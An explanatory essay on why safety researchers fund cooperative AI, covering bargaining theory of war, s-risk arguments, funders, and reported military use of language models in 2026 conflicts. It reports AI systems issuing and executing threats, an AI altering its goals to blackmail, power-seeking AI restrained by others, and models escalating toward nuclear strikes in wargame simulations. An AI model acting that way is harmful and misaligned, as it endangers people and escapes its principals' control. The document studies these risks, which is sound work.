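# Two reasons for cooperative AI research: preventing conflict between people and preventing conflict between AI systems

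## The two rationales and the texts they come from

Cooperative AI is research on helping AI systems and people find and keep to outcomes that benefit all of them. It covers cooperation between people who use AI, between people and machines, and between AI systems that act for different owners. Researchers in the field borrow from game theory, economics, political science and machine learning. Much of their work addresses everyday problems, such as merging traffic and scheduling meetings. But two groups of safety researchers support the field because each thinks it could help prevent a different kind of very large disaster.

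Both groups want to prevent conflict, meaning an outcome of a partly competitive interaction that is worse for every party than another outcome they could have reached. An arms race is the textbook example, which Clifton (2020) models as a Prisoner's Dilemma in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. With his payoffs, two states that both disarm lose 1 each, and two states that both arm lose 2 each. If only one arms, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. Each state does better by arming whatever its rival does, so both arm and end up worse off than if both had disarmed. Destructive conflict also involves deliberate harm, as in a war or a threat that is carried out.

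An AI system usually acts for a person or organisation, called its principal, such as a user, a company or a defence ministry. Researchers call a system intent aligned if it tries to do what its principal wants. Two intent-aligned systems can still fight because their principals want different things. They can also get into a fight that neither principal would have approved of, which is called an unendorsed conflict.

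In the human-conflict rationale, states and companies use AI to attack faster or race harder, or their leaders misread each other in a crisis, leading to a war or race that might not have happened otherwise. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) describes the last steps, in which large automated cyberattacks on power grids and other infrastructure cause political turbulence and conflict between great powers. Those powers then search for devastating weapons, which makes weaponised AI and power-seeking AI more likely. The chain ends in an existential catastrophe, one that permanently curtails humanity's long-term potential.

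The AI-conflict rationale starts from a scenario in which people delegate bargaining and strategy to advanced AI systems. Those systems may be able to commit to demands and threats more firmly than any government can today. Conflict could follow if two systems commit to incompatible demands, or if one carries out a threat because the other refuses to give in. More powerful systems would cause more destruction. The people who developed this argument care most about s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a cosmically significant scale. Their worst case is a conflict in which one side deliberately creates suffering because the other side wants to prevent it.

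### Cooperation in the machine learning safety agenda

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a research roadmap by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues at Berkeley and Google (2021), discusses the worry about conflict but contains almost nothing on cooperative AI. Crediting the human-conflict rationale to this paper alone is therefore convenient but too simple.

The roadmap has four parts. Robustness means withstanding unusual events and attacks, monitoring means spotting hazards, and alignment means giving systems good objectives. The fourth part, systemic safety, concerns the setting in which people use AI rather than the model itself. Hendrycks and colleagues develop two examples of it, one of which is cybersecurity. They warn that models fine-tuned for hacking could sharply lower the skill an attacker needs, and they call attacks on power grids and other critical infrastructure a looming threat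 to international security. They propose using machine learning for defence, such as intrusion detection and automatic patching.

The second example, decision-making, comes closest to the human-conflict rationale. They point out that nuclear weapons are a dependable technology but became especially unsafe during the Cold War, when misunderstanding and political turbulence led to several close calls. A reliable AI system could be similarly dangerous in the hands of a badly informed government. So they propose forecasting tools for political leaders and command centres, and advisory systems that raise questions the leaders have not thought to ask. They hope these tools will reduce rash decisions and inadvertent escalation, and they describe the whole approach as speculative.

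Hendrycks and colleagues discuss cooperation in one sentence, in a passage on what else might one day belong under the heading. They write that using machine learning to help facilitate cooperation "may emerge as a research area". They give no motivation or list of projects for it, though they give both for their two developed examples. The sentence cites only *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a 2020 paper by Allan Dafoe and seven co-authors.

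Revision did not change this. An early version of the roadmap called the fourth part "External Safety" and a later one renamed it "Systemic Safety", but the sentence on cooperation stayed word for word the same. In the abstract, "reducing deployment hazards" became "reducing systemic hazards". The latest abstract still lists the same four problems and does not mention cooperation. Hendrycks (2021) previewed the paper in *Unsolved ML safety problems*, written for the website AIhub in October, and presented robustness, monitoring and alignment but left out the fourth part.

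The audience is part of the explanation. In a comment for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, Hendrycks said that he and his co-authors wrote for machine learning researchers, and that he wanted more than a third of that community to work on safety. A year later, he and a co-author wrote more bluntly that much of the academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. This accounts for the roadmap's restrained tone about catastrophe, but it explains the single sentence on cooperation less well, because cooperation is an easy subject to raise with academics and the roadmap had room for a paragraph on cobra bounties in Delhi.

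### The full entries of 2022

Two follow-ups to the 2021 roadmap made cooperative AI a separate problem. They are *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (2022), which Hendrycks co-wrote for the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with limited resources, and the paper by Hendrycks and Mazeika. Both cover much of the roadmap again, but present the research explicitly as a way to reduce existential risk, and rate each problem from one to three on importance, neglectedness and tractability. Each of the three problems under systemic safety has the same ratings in both.

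| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning for cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Machine learning for better forecasting and decisions | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Cooperative AI | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The forum post gives a reason for each rating. Cooperative AI gets the top mark for importance because, within systemic safety, it is the problem most directly aimed at existential risk from AI, and the top mark for neglectedness because few researchers work on it. It gets a low mark for tractability because, in 2022, it was hard to do meaningful research on several agents that each make long sequences of decisions. Of the eleven other problems that Hendrycks and Mazeika rate, only transparency and automated moral philosophy score as low on tractability.

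These numbers deserve little weight, since Hendrycks and Mazeika call them rough estimates that will likely change, and nobody derived them from anything. The tractability score is probably the most outdated, because it describes multi-agent research in 2022, before agents built on language models were common. More important for the present question, the "importance" score measures how directly the work bears on existential risk from AI, and it rests on a mixture of reasons.

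The first reason Hendrycks and Mazeika give in their paper is explicitly the human-conflict rationale. They argue that cooperation makes conflict less likely and the world less politically turbulent.

The forum post gives the most space to a different reason, which has little to do with wars between states. If many AI systems can cooperate, they can jointly restrain one that seeks power. Hendrycks and his co-author say the group must be stronger than the system it restrains, and they argue that this is plausible. They reason that greater intelligence does not by itself give control over everybody else, since the person with the highest IQ does not rule the world. Tracking and regulating concentrations of the chips that AI runs on could also help keep any one system from outgrowing the rest. They concede, however, that in some environments small advantages multiply and the top few dominate.

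The forum post's list of additional motives includes one that would fit the other rationale. If each superintelligence is fully aligned with one individual, the systems and their owners "can end up in game-theoretic tragedies", where the result is terrible for all of them even though every system does what its owner wants. Hendrycks and Mazeika do not include this motive in their shorter entry.

Their paper also lists specific hazards and the research that would help with each. Under weaponised AI, they credit cyberdefence with making emergent conflicts less likely, and better forecasting with reducing conflict and turbulence. They include cooperative AI for its potential to help rein in AI weapons that already exist. So even in 2022, when they had come to rate cooperative AI above neighbouring research areas, they looked mainly to those areas to prevent human conflict. A funder who cites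 the score of three as an endorsement of cooperative AI *for preventing wars between people* is reading too much into it.

### The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda

The AI-conflict rationale is older and has a longer written record. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to reduce s-risks, began posting its agenda on the forum LessWrong in December 2019, with a preface explaining its reasons. The full agenda, by Jesse Clifton, appeared in January 2020, well over a year before the machine learning roadmap. It gave the argument its public form, though the Center has since moved on to newer priorities.

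The definition of an s-risk was unsettled at the time. An earlier definition required suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. A reader of the preface objected that this would cover a fairly benign future in which a slightly more competent humanity settles many planets and lives on them much as it does now. The Center on Long-Term Risk then redefined an s-risk as the risk of an event that brings about suffering in cosmically significant amounts, where "significant" means relative to the suffering one should expect in the future and could affect. Under this definition, a very large future with a small share of misery no longer qualifies just because it contains far more suffering than the past.

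The preface lists malevolence, accident and conflict as ways an s-risk might arise, and places conflict among the most important, tractable and neglected of them, mainly because of strategic threats. Someone who wants to extort a concession threatens a harm that the target dreads. If the target cares about the welfare of others, the obvious threat is to make others suffer. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore thinks that threats against altruistic values may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. It adds that such threats have endangered civilisation before, as in the Cold War, and that powerful AI could greatly increase the harm a threatener can inflict.

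A contributor to the Alignment Newsletter, commenting under the preface, reached a similar ranking by elimination. The contributor argued that an AI system with no moral concerns might well kill people who are in its way, but has little reason to want them to *suffer* unless conflict or threats give it one. Another reader disagreed, arguing that a civilisation that spans galaxies and uses 0.01% of its resources on simulations of nature, or on extremely realistic video games, could produce more suffering than Earth has ever seen without any threats. The contributor then narrowed the claim to the worst cases, in which something is optimising for suffering on a wide scale.

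That exchange was about all the published support for the ranking at the time. It offered a plausible mechanism, a historical analogy and an argument that the alternatives look weaker, but no estimate of how likely any of it was. The same newsletter contributor thought the agenda made sense for people who believe s-risks far outweigh every other risk. The contributor thought everyone else should expect more from technical work on AI systems that do not care about people, a failure that seemed both more likely and easier to work on.

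Clifton's agenda covers more than its preface does. It addresses catastrophic failures of cooperation once *transformative* AI exists, meaning AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. These failures include destructive conflict, coercion, and prolonged dilemmas like the arms race. He expects the losses from bad bargaining to grow, perhaps massively, as the parties become more powerful. He also argues that machines could bargain differently from people because they may be better able to make credible commitments, to modify themselves or build successors, and to model one another.

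The preface to Clifton's agenda refers to threats by "powerful AI agents or AI-assisted humans", and Clifton emphasizes the second group. He writes that catastrophic failures of cooperation may also occur among people who use narrow but powerful AI tools, whereas much long-term safety research assumes AI systems that behave like agents with their own goals. His scope would therefore include a conflict between two governments that have superb planning and surveillance software but no autonomous agents. He devotes a section of the agenda to humans in the loop and draws many of his models from the study of war between states.

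One reader asked whether a focus on s-risks leads to different technical goals. The agenda's author replied, speaking for himself, that it definitely changes what one would prioritize within AI safety, but that he had tried to choose directions that matter especially for s-risks and are also valuable to people who do not share that focus. As a result, the agenda is hard to tell apart from general cooperation research by its list of topics alone.

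### The field in between, and who pays for it

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, the paper behind the single sentence from 2021, does not commit to either rationale. Dafoe is a political scientist who studies AI governance, and most of his co-authors worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They treat cooperation as a general problem, from driving and scheduling to peace and pandemic preparedness, and want AI research to help with all of it, whether the parties are people, machines or both. Someone who holds either rationale could support that programme.

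The Cooperative AI Foundation, announced in a commentary in *Nature* on 4 May 2021, started with a commitment of $15 million from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit that described its purpose as improving the quality of life of future generations. The foundation's stated mission is to support research that improves the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI for the benefit of all humanity. Its prospective trustees were Dafoe, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Ruairi Donnelly. The foundation and its funding were already in place when the machine learning roadmap, published that autumn, described cooperation as an area that might emerge.

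The funder began in 2019 and was renamed Polaris Ventures in July 2022, when it held about $200 million, according to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* entry. It is now called Macroscopic Ventures, and the Cooperative AI Foundation credits the $15 million to it under that name. According to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* entry, it made around $30 million in grants in 2025 and has three aims: reducing existential risks from conflict (for example, through cooperative AI), preventing catastrophic misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical actors, and improving the welfare of AI systems. The first two closely match concerns in the Center on Long-Term Risk's preface, and the third is similar to the preface's concern for digital minds. The Center has also received grants from the funder.

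One philanthropic source has therefore funded both the group that developed the AI-conflict rationale and the foundation that supports the field at large. The foundation's mission and trustees are much broader than those of an s-risk organisation, but its grants have leaned towards interactions between AI systems. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements*, its first major grant was $500,000 for a laboratory that Vincent Conitzer leads at Carnegie Mellon University, and the original funder added $3 million. The laboratory aims to develop a game theory fit for advanced autonomous agents, with a focus on achieving cooperation.

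Other funders have joined since. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* offers individual grants of up to $1 million for work on the risks of large ecosystems of interacting agents deployed by many actors. (ARIA is the British government's agency for high-risk research.) That theme fits the AI-conflict rationale, but it also includes accidents and cascading errors that don't involve conflict.

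Hendrycks held fellowships from the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder, when he wrote the 2021 roadmap. By May 2023, when he summarised it for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, he was director of the Center for AI Safety.

### Where the emphasis differs

The literature overlaps too much to divide cleanly into two schools. Hendrycks and his co-authors include tragedies between loyal superintelligences, and Clifton includes governments with clever software. The two sides differ in what they emphasize.

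The two rationales differ first in who is in conflict. In the human-conflict rationale, the parties are states, companies and their leaders, and AI is a weapon, an adviser or the technology they are racing to build. In the AI-conflict rationale, at least in the central cases, AI systems make the demands and threats, and people may learn of a failed negotiation only from its results.

The choice of research depends more on whether people want the conflict. Leaders in a nuclear crisis may dread war, but people still order each step towards it, and sometimes a government does prefer to fight. AI systems could get into a conflict that all their principals would have forbidden. Better intent alignment should help prevent such a conflict, because a system that understands and shares its principal's wishes has a reason to stay out. It helps much less when a government wants to win, and may make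 the AI systems that government uses as weapons more dependable.

The two rationales also involve different worst outcomes. For Hendrycks and Mazeika it is extinction or some other permanent end to humanity's prospects, and for the Center on Long-Term Risk it is suffering on a scale that could be far worse than extinction. Hendrycks and Mazeika fear a single system that overpowers everybody, so they want power spread among many agents that can hold one another in check. Clifton observes that a single dominant actor would seem to make conflict *less* likely, at least once it had achieved dominance, but he adds that research on international relations gives reason to doubt so simple an answer, and he leaves the question open. A funder who cares about both outcomes will soon need an answer, because a policy that spreads AI capability widely could lower one risk and raise the other.

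## Diagnosing why parties fight when a deal would leave both better off

Both rationales need an explanation of why parties fight at all. War destroys lives, money and territory that the two sides could have shared, so both should prefer to agree on something close to the war's likely result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what stops political leaders from doing this, and used the bargaining model of war to answer. Research on both kinds of conflict now uses this model. Clifton's agenda starts from it, as does Hendrycks's textbook, the AI Safety Book. The textbook's *Conflict* section lists power shifts, hidden information and indivisible stakes as reasons why AI agents might fight when they could negotiate.

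### Why a better deal should exist

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute something worth 100 to each of them. Both know that A would win a war with probability 0.6, that the winner would take everything, and that the war would cost each side 10. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. A should accept any settlement that gives it more than 50, and B any that leaves it more than 30, so both would do better than war with any split that gives A between 50 and 70.

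Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is the sum of the two sides' costs, here 20, because that is what they save by not fighting. If war cost each side only 1, the range would shrink to between 59 and 61, but it would still exist.

The model undermines two familiar explanations of war. Expecting to gain more than it loses does not explain why a state fights, because a deal can give it even more. In this example, A expects to gain 50 from war but would rather have 55 without one. Fearon argues that the lack of a world government is not enough to explain war either, because it makes war possible but gives no one a reason to choose it over a deal that is better for both sides.

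Fearon's result requires that both sides recognise there is one true probability of victory, that neither enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that they can divide the stake finely. He doubts that many leaders have been gamblers of this kind, though he allows that Hitler may have been one.

### Hidden information

Suppose the two sides disagree about the odds. A believes it would win with probability 0.8, so it values war at 70 and wants at least that much. B thinks A's chance is only 0.5, so it values war at 40 and will concede at most 60. No split satisfies both. This happens whenever the gap between the two estimates, multiplied by the stake, exceeds the combined cost of war. Here the gap times the stake is 30, and the combined cost is 20.

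Rational parties with the same evidence should reach the same estimate. Fearon therefore attributes differing estimates to private information, meaning facts that one side knows about its weapons, plans, allies or resolve and the other does not. One of his cases is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. His estimate was better informed, because Japan had excellent intelligence on Russian forces in the region and its leaders knew how much a decade of reform had improved their own army. Russia made no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria, largely because its leaders thought Japan would not dare to attack.

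Japan could not just tell Russia how strong it was. Russia would have had no reason to believe it, and a convincing account of how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia prepare. Fearon argues that if A demands less whenever B claims to be ready to fight, B gains by making that claim whether or not it is true, so A learns nothing from it. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but three days earlier the German secretary of state had told Germany's ambassador in London to expect some bluster from St Petersburg.

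A statement becomes believable when the speaker backs it with an action that a bluffer would be unwilling to take. A government can mobilise troops, for instance, or stake its reputation with its own voters. But these signals often work because they make war more likely, so a state may have to run a real risk of war to prove that it is willing to fight.

War can also follow when both sides agree on the odds but one doesn't know how much the other minds fighting. In the base case, A wins with probability 0.6. Suppose war would do B either 10 or 30 units of harm. B will accept a demand for 70 in either case, but will accept a demand for 90 only if the harm would be 30. If A thinks there is a 60% chance of that, demanding 90 gives it an expected 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74. This is more than the 70 it could get safely, so A demands 90 and accepts a 40% chance of war.

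But information cannot be the whole explanation. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. By then the fighters usually know a good deal about each other's strength and resolve. He also thinks the information explanation gives a strange account of the 1930s, in which Britain went to war because its leaders did not know what would satisfy Hitler and offered too little. In fact they became more willing to fight as they grew surer of what he wanted. A few days before the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that if Hitler really meant to annex land in the East, he saw no way of accommodating him.

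*War Is in the Error Term* accepts Fearon's conditions as necessary for war but denies that they are sufficient. It compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If that is right, a funder can use a diagnosis to learn which obstacles raise the risk of war, but not to predict which crisis will become a war.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two sides can go to war even if they keep no secrets from each other. Suppose A and B have 100 to divide this year and another 100 next year. A would win a war this year with probability 0.8, but a war next year with probability only 0.2. Each side loses 10 if they fight, and the winner of a war this year gets everything in both years. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 to A.

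If A keeps the peace, the most it can get this year is the whole 100. Next year B could fight and expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70, so B will not let A have more than 30. Peace is therefore worth at most 130 to A, less than it expects from attacking, so A attacks.

War now is worth only 30 to B, so both would prefer a deal that gave A 100 this year and 60 next year, for totals of 160 and 40. But next year B will do better by fighting than by handing over the 60, and both sides know it. B would therefore benefit from being able to commit to the deal now. As Fearon stresses, A attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once B is stronger, not because it expects B to attack later.

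Powell found more generally that bargaining breaks down when power shifts between one period and the next by more than the parties save by keeping the peace. In the example, the value of war to B rises from 30 to 70, a shift of 40, while peace saves only 20. When power shifts more slowly, the parties have time to adjust the terms. If A's chance of winning had fallen to 0.5 instead of 0.2, the shift would have been 10 and peace could have given A as much as 160.

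That makes rapid progress in AI a worry. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers the risk that countries will start a preventive conflict because they fear a rival's AI systems would let it overpower them. The rival might try to reassure them by committing to restraint, but to be believed, it would need to prove claims about what its AI systems can and will do. The paper lists several unsolved technical problems in proving such claims.

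Powell shows that an advantage to striking first creates the same kind of shift, because a side that waits gives the other the chance to attack. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.5 if B does. A then needs at least 65 to accept peace, while B will concede at most 60 because it could also strike first, so no division satisfies both. Fearon doubts that such an advantage often causes a war by itself, since the powers of 1914 had lived in peace with the same weapons until that July. He thinks it is more likely to narrow the range of deals both sides would accept and make other obstacles harder to overcome.

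A concession can also shift power. When states bargain over high ground such as the Golan Heights, whoever gains it is better placed to demand more. Fearon found that such bargaining does not lead to war if each small concession changes the military balance only slightly. Powell adds that a sudden jump in the balance can still lead to war.

In these stories, B lacks a commitment device, something that compels it to keep its word. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes soft devices, such as a penalty for breaking a treaty, from hard ones that remove the option of backing out, as when an army burns its boats so that it can't retreat. A commitment can be unconditional or depend on what somebody else does, such as a promise to disarm if a rival disarms.

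### Stakes that cannot be split

Some disputes seem to leave nothing to divide, because only one side can have the throne or the holy site. Clifton answers with an example of simulated conflict, in which two countries, A and B, want a territory they cannot share. They agree to let a single draw from a war simulator they both trust decide who gets it. The draw gives each country the same odds as a war would, without the losses from fighting. With the numbers from the base case, A's expected payoff rises from 50 to 60 and B's from 30 to 40.

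Fearon accepted indivisible stakes as a possible but uncommon explanation of war, because states can usually pay each other, bring in other issues or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did to allocate construction contracts. Powell denies that it is a separate explanation. Both sides always do better with a lottery that has the same odds as a war than with the war, so a better deal always exists. The difficulty is holding the loser to it. If B loses the draw, it gets nothing, while fighting is still worth 30.

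The simulator therefore helps only countries that can commit to accepting its result. They must also give it honest data about their forces, which brings back the problem of hidden information. So Clifton treats information and commitment problems as the two most important explanations for fighting.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken

Game theorists often reduce these situations to a choice between cooperating and defecting. The arms race in Clifton's agenda is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Chicken takes its name from two drivers who race towards each other, where cooperating means swerving. Clifton gives them these payoffs:

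| Game | Both cooperate | Only one cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −1 each | −3 for the cooperator, 0 for the defector | −2 each |
| Chicken | 0 each | −1 for the cooperator, 1 for the defector | −10 each |

Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes two motives for defecting. Greed is the hope of doing better than mutual cooperation, and fear is the worry about being the only one who cooperates. Players of the Prisoner's Dilemma have both motives. Players of Chicken have only greed, because swerving is the better choice even against a driver who won't swerve. It loses 1, while driving on loses 10.

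*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a game-theoretic benchmark of AI safety risks, matches the Prisoner's Dilemma to capability races and Chicken to brinkmanship. In one of its scenarios, a defence minister negotiating limits on autonomous strike drones faces the same dilemma as the states in Clifton's arms race.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a commitment problem in Fearon's sense because a binding contract would solve it. Chicken is harder to fix. It has two stable outcomes, in each of which one driver swerves and the other drives on, and each driver prefers the outcome in which the other swerves. If they cannot settle on either, they may each randomise. With Clifton's payoffs, each then drives on one time in ten, and they crash in one game out of a hundred. Both drivers can be rational and have no private information, yet still guess wrong about each other. Commitment races begin because a driver who can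 visibly throw away the steering wheel has a reason to do it before the other does.

### Causes outside the model

Fearon set aside wars that happen because leaders misjudge them or because leaders enjoy the benefits while other people suffer the harm. He thought these causes mattered, and a funder who wants to prevent real wars cannot ignore them.

Misperception can produce conflicting estimates, just as hidden information can. Nationalist leaders may convince themselves that their soldiers are braver, or two competent staffs may study the same complicated evidence and reach different conclusions. Misperception and hidden information need different remedies, because sharing secrets will do little to persuade a leader who dismisses whatever the other side reveals.

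Powell models leaders who gain from war at their country's expense. Suppose, for illustration, that war destroys a tenth of a stake worth 100, and country A would win with probability 0.6. As a country, A should accept anything above 54, and country B should concede up to 64. But A's ruling faction keeps 80% of the country's gains while in power and gets 20% if it loses office. It has a 50% chance of staying in power after a settlement and a 90% chance after a victory. The faction therefore needs a settlement of about 80 to prefer peace, and because B will concede at most 64, the two sides fail to reach a deal that would be good for both countries.

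The basic model also assumes that keeping the peace costs nothing. Powell notes that a state may prefer to fight if deterring its rival forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship.

Spite makes bargaining harder because a spiteful party counts the other side's losses as gains. If A in the base case cares as much about hurting B as about helping itself, the least it will accept rises from 50 to 60. If B feels the same way, the most it will concede falls from 70 to 60, leaving 60 as the only deal both would accept. Pure malice is probably rare, but milder spite still narrows the range of acceptable deals, so the other obstacles can more easily prevent agreement.

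### What AI changes

AI could help people who are bargaining estimate the likely course of a war, but it also adds a new source of error, because each side can misjudge the other's AI. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model to a war between people and AI systems with human-level power. He argues that AI capabilities are hard to measure and that steady growth in data and computing power can produce sudden jumps in ability. Both points seem to apply to two governments that rely on AI. His remedies include better measurement and a cap on capability gains. He also worries that people and AI systems would lack focal points, the obvious shared limits that help enemies restrain a war. Two human governments could limit a war by sparing each other's cities, but AI systems may have no cities.

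AI systems that bargain with each other might have tools that governments lack, such as the ability to read each other's source code. Clifton describes a game in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation is stable if both players submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, because a player who changes the code will face defection. But the code must control what the system does. If a robot's program outputs "cooperate" but nothing forces the robot to press the matching button, reading the program gives the other player little evidence of what the robot will do.

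Other tools help parties share secrets safely and keep promises. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better. Two such systems might let copies of themselves inspect each other and report back only what the bargain requires. They might also build a joint successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* studies agents that reveal private information only if the other side commits to a particular agreement. Something similar would have let Japan prove its strength in 1904 while protecting its war plans.

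*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an AI system might change its own goals to become better at bargaining and making promises, but also at threats and blackmail. This would work only if others could at least partly observe those goals.

These tools may arrive too late. Clifton warns that early systems might be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect an opponent or design a trustworthy successor. Even a system that could make itself more transparent might fall dangerously behind while it did so. Partly improving systems' ability to commit could also make matters worse by encouraging more threats. Perfect tools would not end the danger of Chicken either, because each system may have to commit before it knows what the other has committed to. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A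 high-level model of AI bargaining* therefore starts by assuming full credibility and no private information. The paper describes this as a substantial simplification, but one that is unlikely to change which remedies look most promising.

The table gives the diagnosis for both settings. A dispute can have several causes, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* notes that solving an information problem can sometimes substitute for solving a commitment problem.

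| Cause | Sign of it | When people bargain | When AI systems bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | The sides' estimates clash because each has secrets | AI may improve intelligence, but secret AI capabilities are hard to verify | Readable code or inspected copies could verify claims, unless the systems are too opaque or complex |
| Shifting power or first-strike advantage | One side expects worse terms if it waits | Fast AI progress leaves less time to adjust a deal; verified limits could help | A successor built to keep a treaty could make promises binding; sudden capability gains could come first |
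| Indivisible stakes | Only one side can have the prize | A trusted simulation could set fair odds, but the loser must comply | Systems could bind themselves to a lottery before the draw |
| Incompatible commitments | Each side expects the other to yield | Automated responses could leave leaders less time to back down | Firm commitments could lock in a clash; conditional ones could leave a way out |
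| Misperception | The sides read the same evidence differently | AI advice could correct a leader's errors or reinforce them | Systems could copy human biases or misread unfamiliar opponents |
| Decision-makers who escape the costs | Leaders gain from a war that hurts their country | Autonomous weapons could spare a leader's own troops and lower the political price | A system could pursue its goal while its principal bears the damage |
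| Spite | One side pays to hurt the other | AI could make harm cheaper without changing the motive | Training that rewards beating opponents could select for spite; self-modification could remove it or entrench it |

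## Tracing how AI could worsen wars and races between people

Preventing conflict between people is a reason for cooperative AI research only if AI strengthens some cause of war or racing, and the result is bad enough to threaten humanity's future. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how this could happen, with automated retaliation as a central example. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm and ignored it. The paper argues that the same false alarm could have triggered a nuclear war if an AI system had been in charge.

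They also worry about a "flash war", named after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which trading algorithms reacted to one another and turned an ordinary market movement into a collapse. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) describes it as a trillion-dollar crash that lasted about 36 minutes. If several countries automate their defences, one error could set off attacks and counter-attacks too quickly for anyone to step in, and a country might not recover as the market soon did. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside add that commanders could blame their machines for violations of the laws of war, and that rapid change in weapons would make it harder for governments to estimate their chances of winning.

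The evidence for the different parts of this story is very uneven.

### Decisions faster than people can check

Speed is the best-documented part of how AI could worsen wars. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. They had help from the Maven Smart System, Palantir's command and intelligence platform.

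The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, drawing on the Guardian and the Washington Post, reports that the Maven system included Claude, Anthropic's language model. The system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It also recommended weapons and assessed the legal grounds for a strike. Planning that used to take days or weeks took minutes or seconds, a speedup academics call decision compression.

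A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds. Many officers work in parallel, so this is not how long anyone spent on a particular target. But people still have to check the output, and AI speeds up checking less than any other step. David Leslie, an ethicist who has watched demonstrations of such systems, warned of "cognitive off-loading", in which the people who approve a strike feel detached from it because they have left the thinking to a machine.

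Outsiders cannot easily find out how often that happened. Early in the war, a missile hit a school in southern Iran and killed 165 people, according to Iranian state media, though nobody has independently verified the figure. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, did not know what part Claude had played.

Other cases suggest that this kind of use is becoming routine. More than 20,000 US military personnel were using Maven by May 2025. *UI v smrtonosni vlogi*, from the Slovenian news site 24ur, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Pentagon used Claude in the January 2026 operation that seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A former Pentagon official guessed that Claude was used there for fairly mundane tasks, such as scanning maps and local media. By June the US government had said that it also used Grok,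 Elon Musk's AI model, in strikes on Iran, according to The Express Tribune's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026). An Iran-linked adversary also used Claude to try to target US naval forces, according to an Anthropic disclosure covered in CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*.

In each of these cases, a government or armed group had already decided to fight, and AI helped it fight faster. A flash war would require systems on both sides that can strike back across a border without waiting for approval. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) comes closest to describing one side of this, citing Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, as a case in which people only set the acceptable thresholds and the system did the rest. Nuclear weapons are further from this kind of automation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen,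 Reynolds et al., 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use them.

Even with those promises, a leader who is formally in control may have only minutes to judge a machine's warning. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) gives the example of a planning system that wrongly reports an imminent attack. Petrov was able to doubt his computer partly because he had reason to think it unreliable. An officer whose system has been right a thousand times in a row may find it harder to doubt a false warning.

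### Errors in advice during a crisis

Real crises are rare, and governments keep their deliberations secret, so researchers have studied AI advice by putting language models in charge of imaginary countries.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran 150 simulations, testing each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios. In each simulation, one model played all eight countries, choosing from 27 actions over 14 turns. The researchers scored each action by severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. Every model escalated at the start, and none de-escalated to a statistically significant degree afterwards. In the scenario that began peacefully, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. Scores sometimes jumped by more than half in a single turn, and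 the researchers found no pattern that predicted these jumps.

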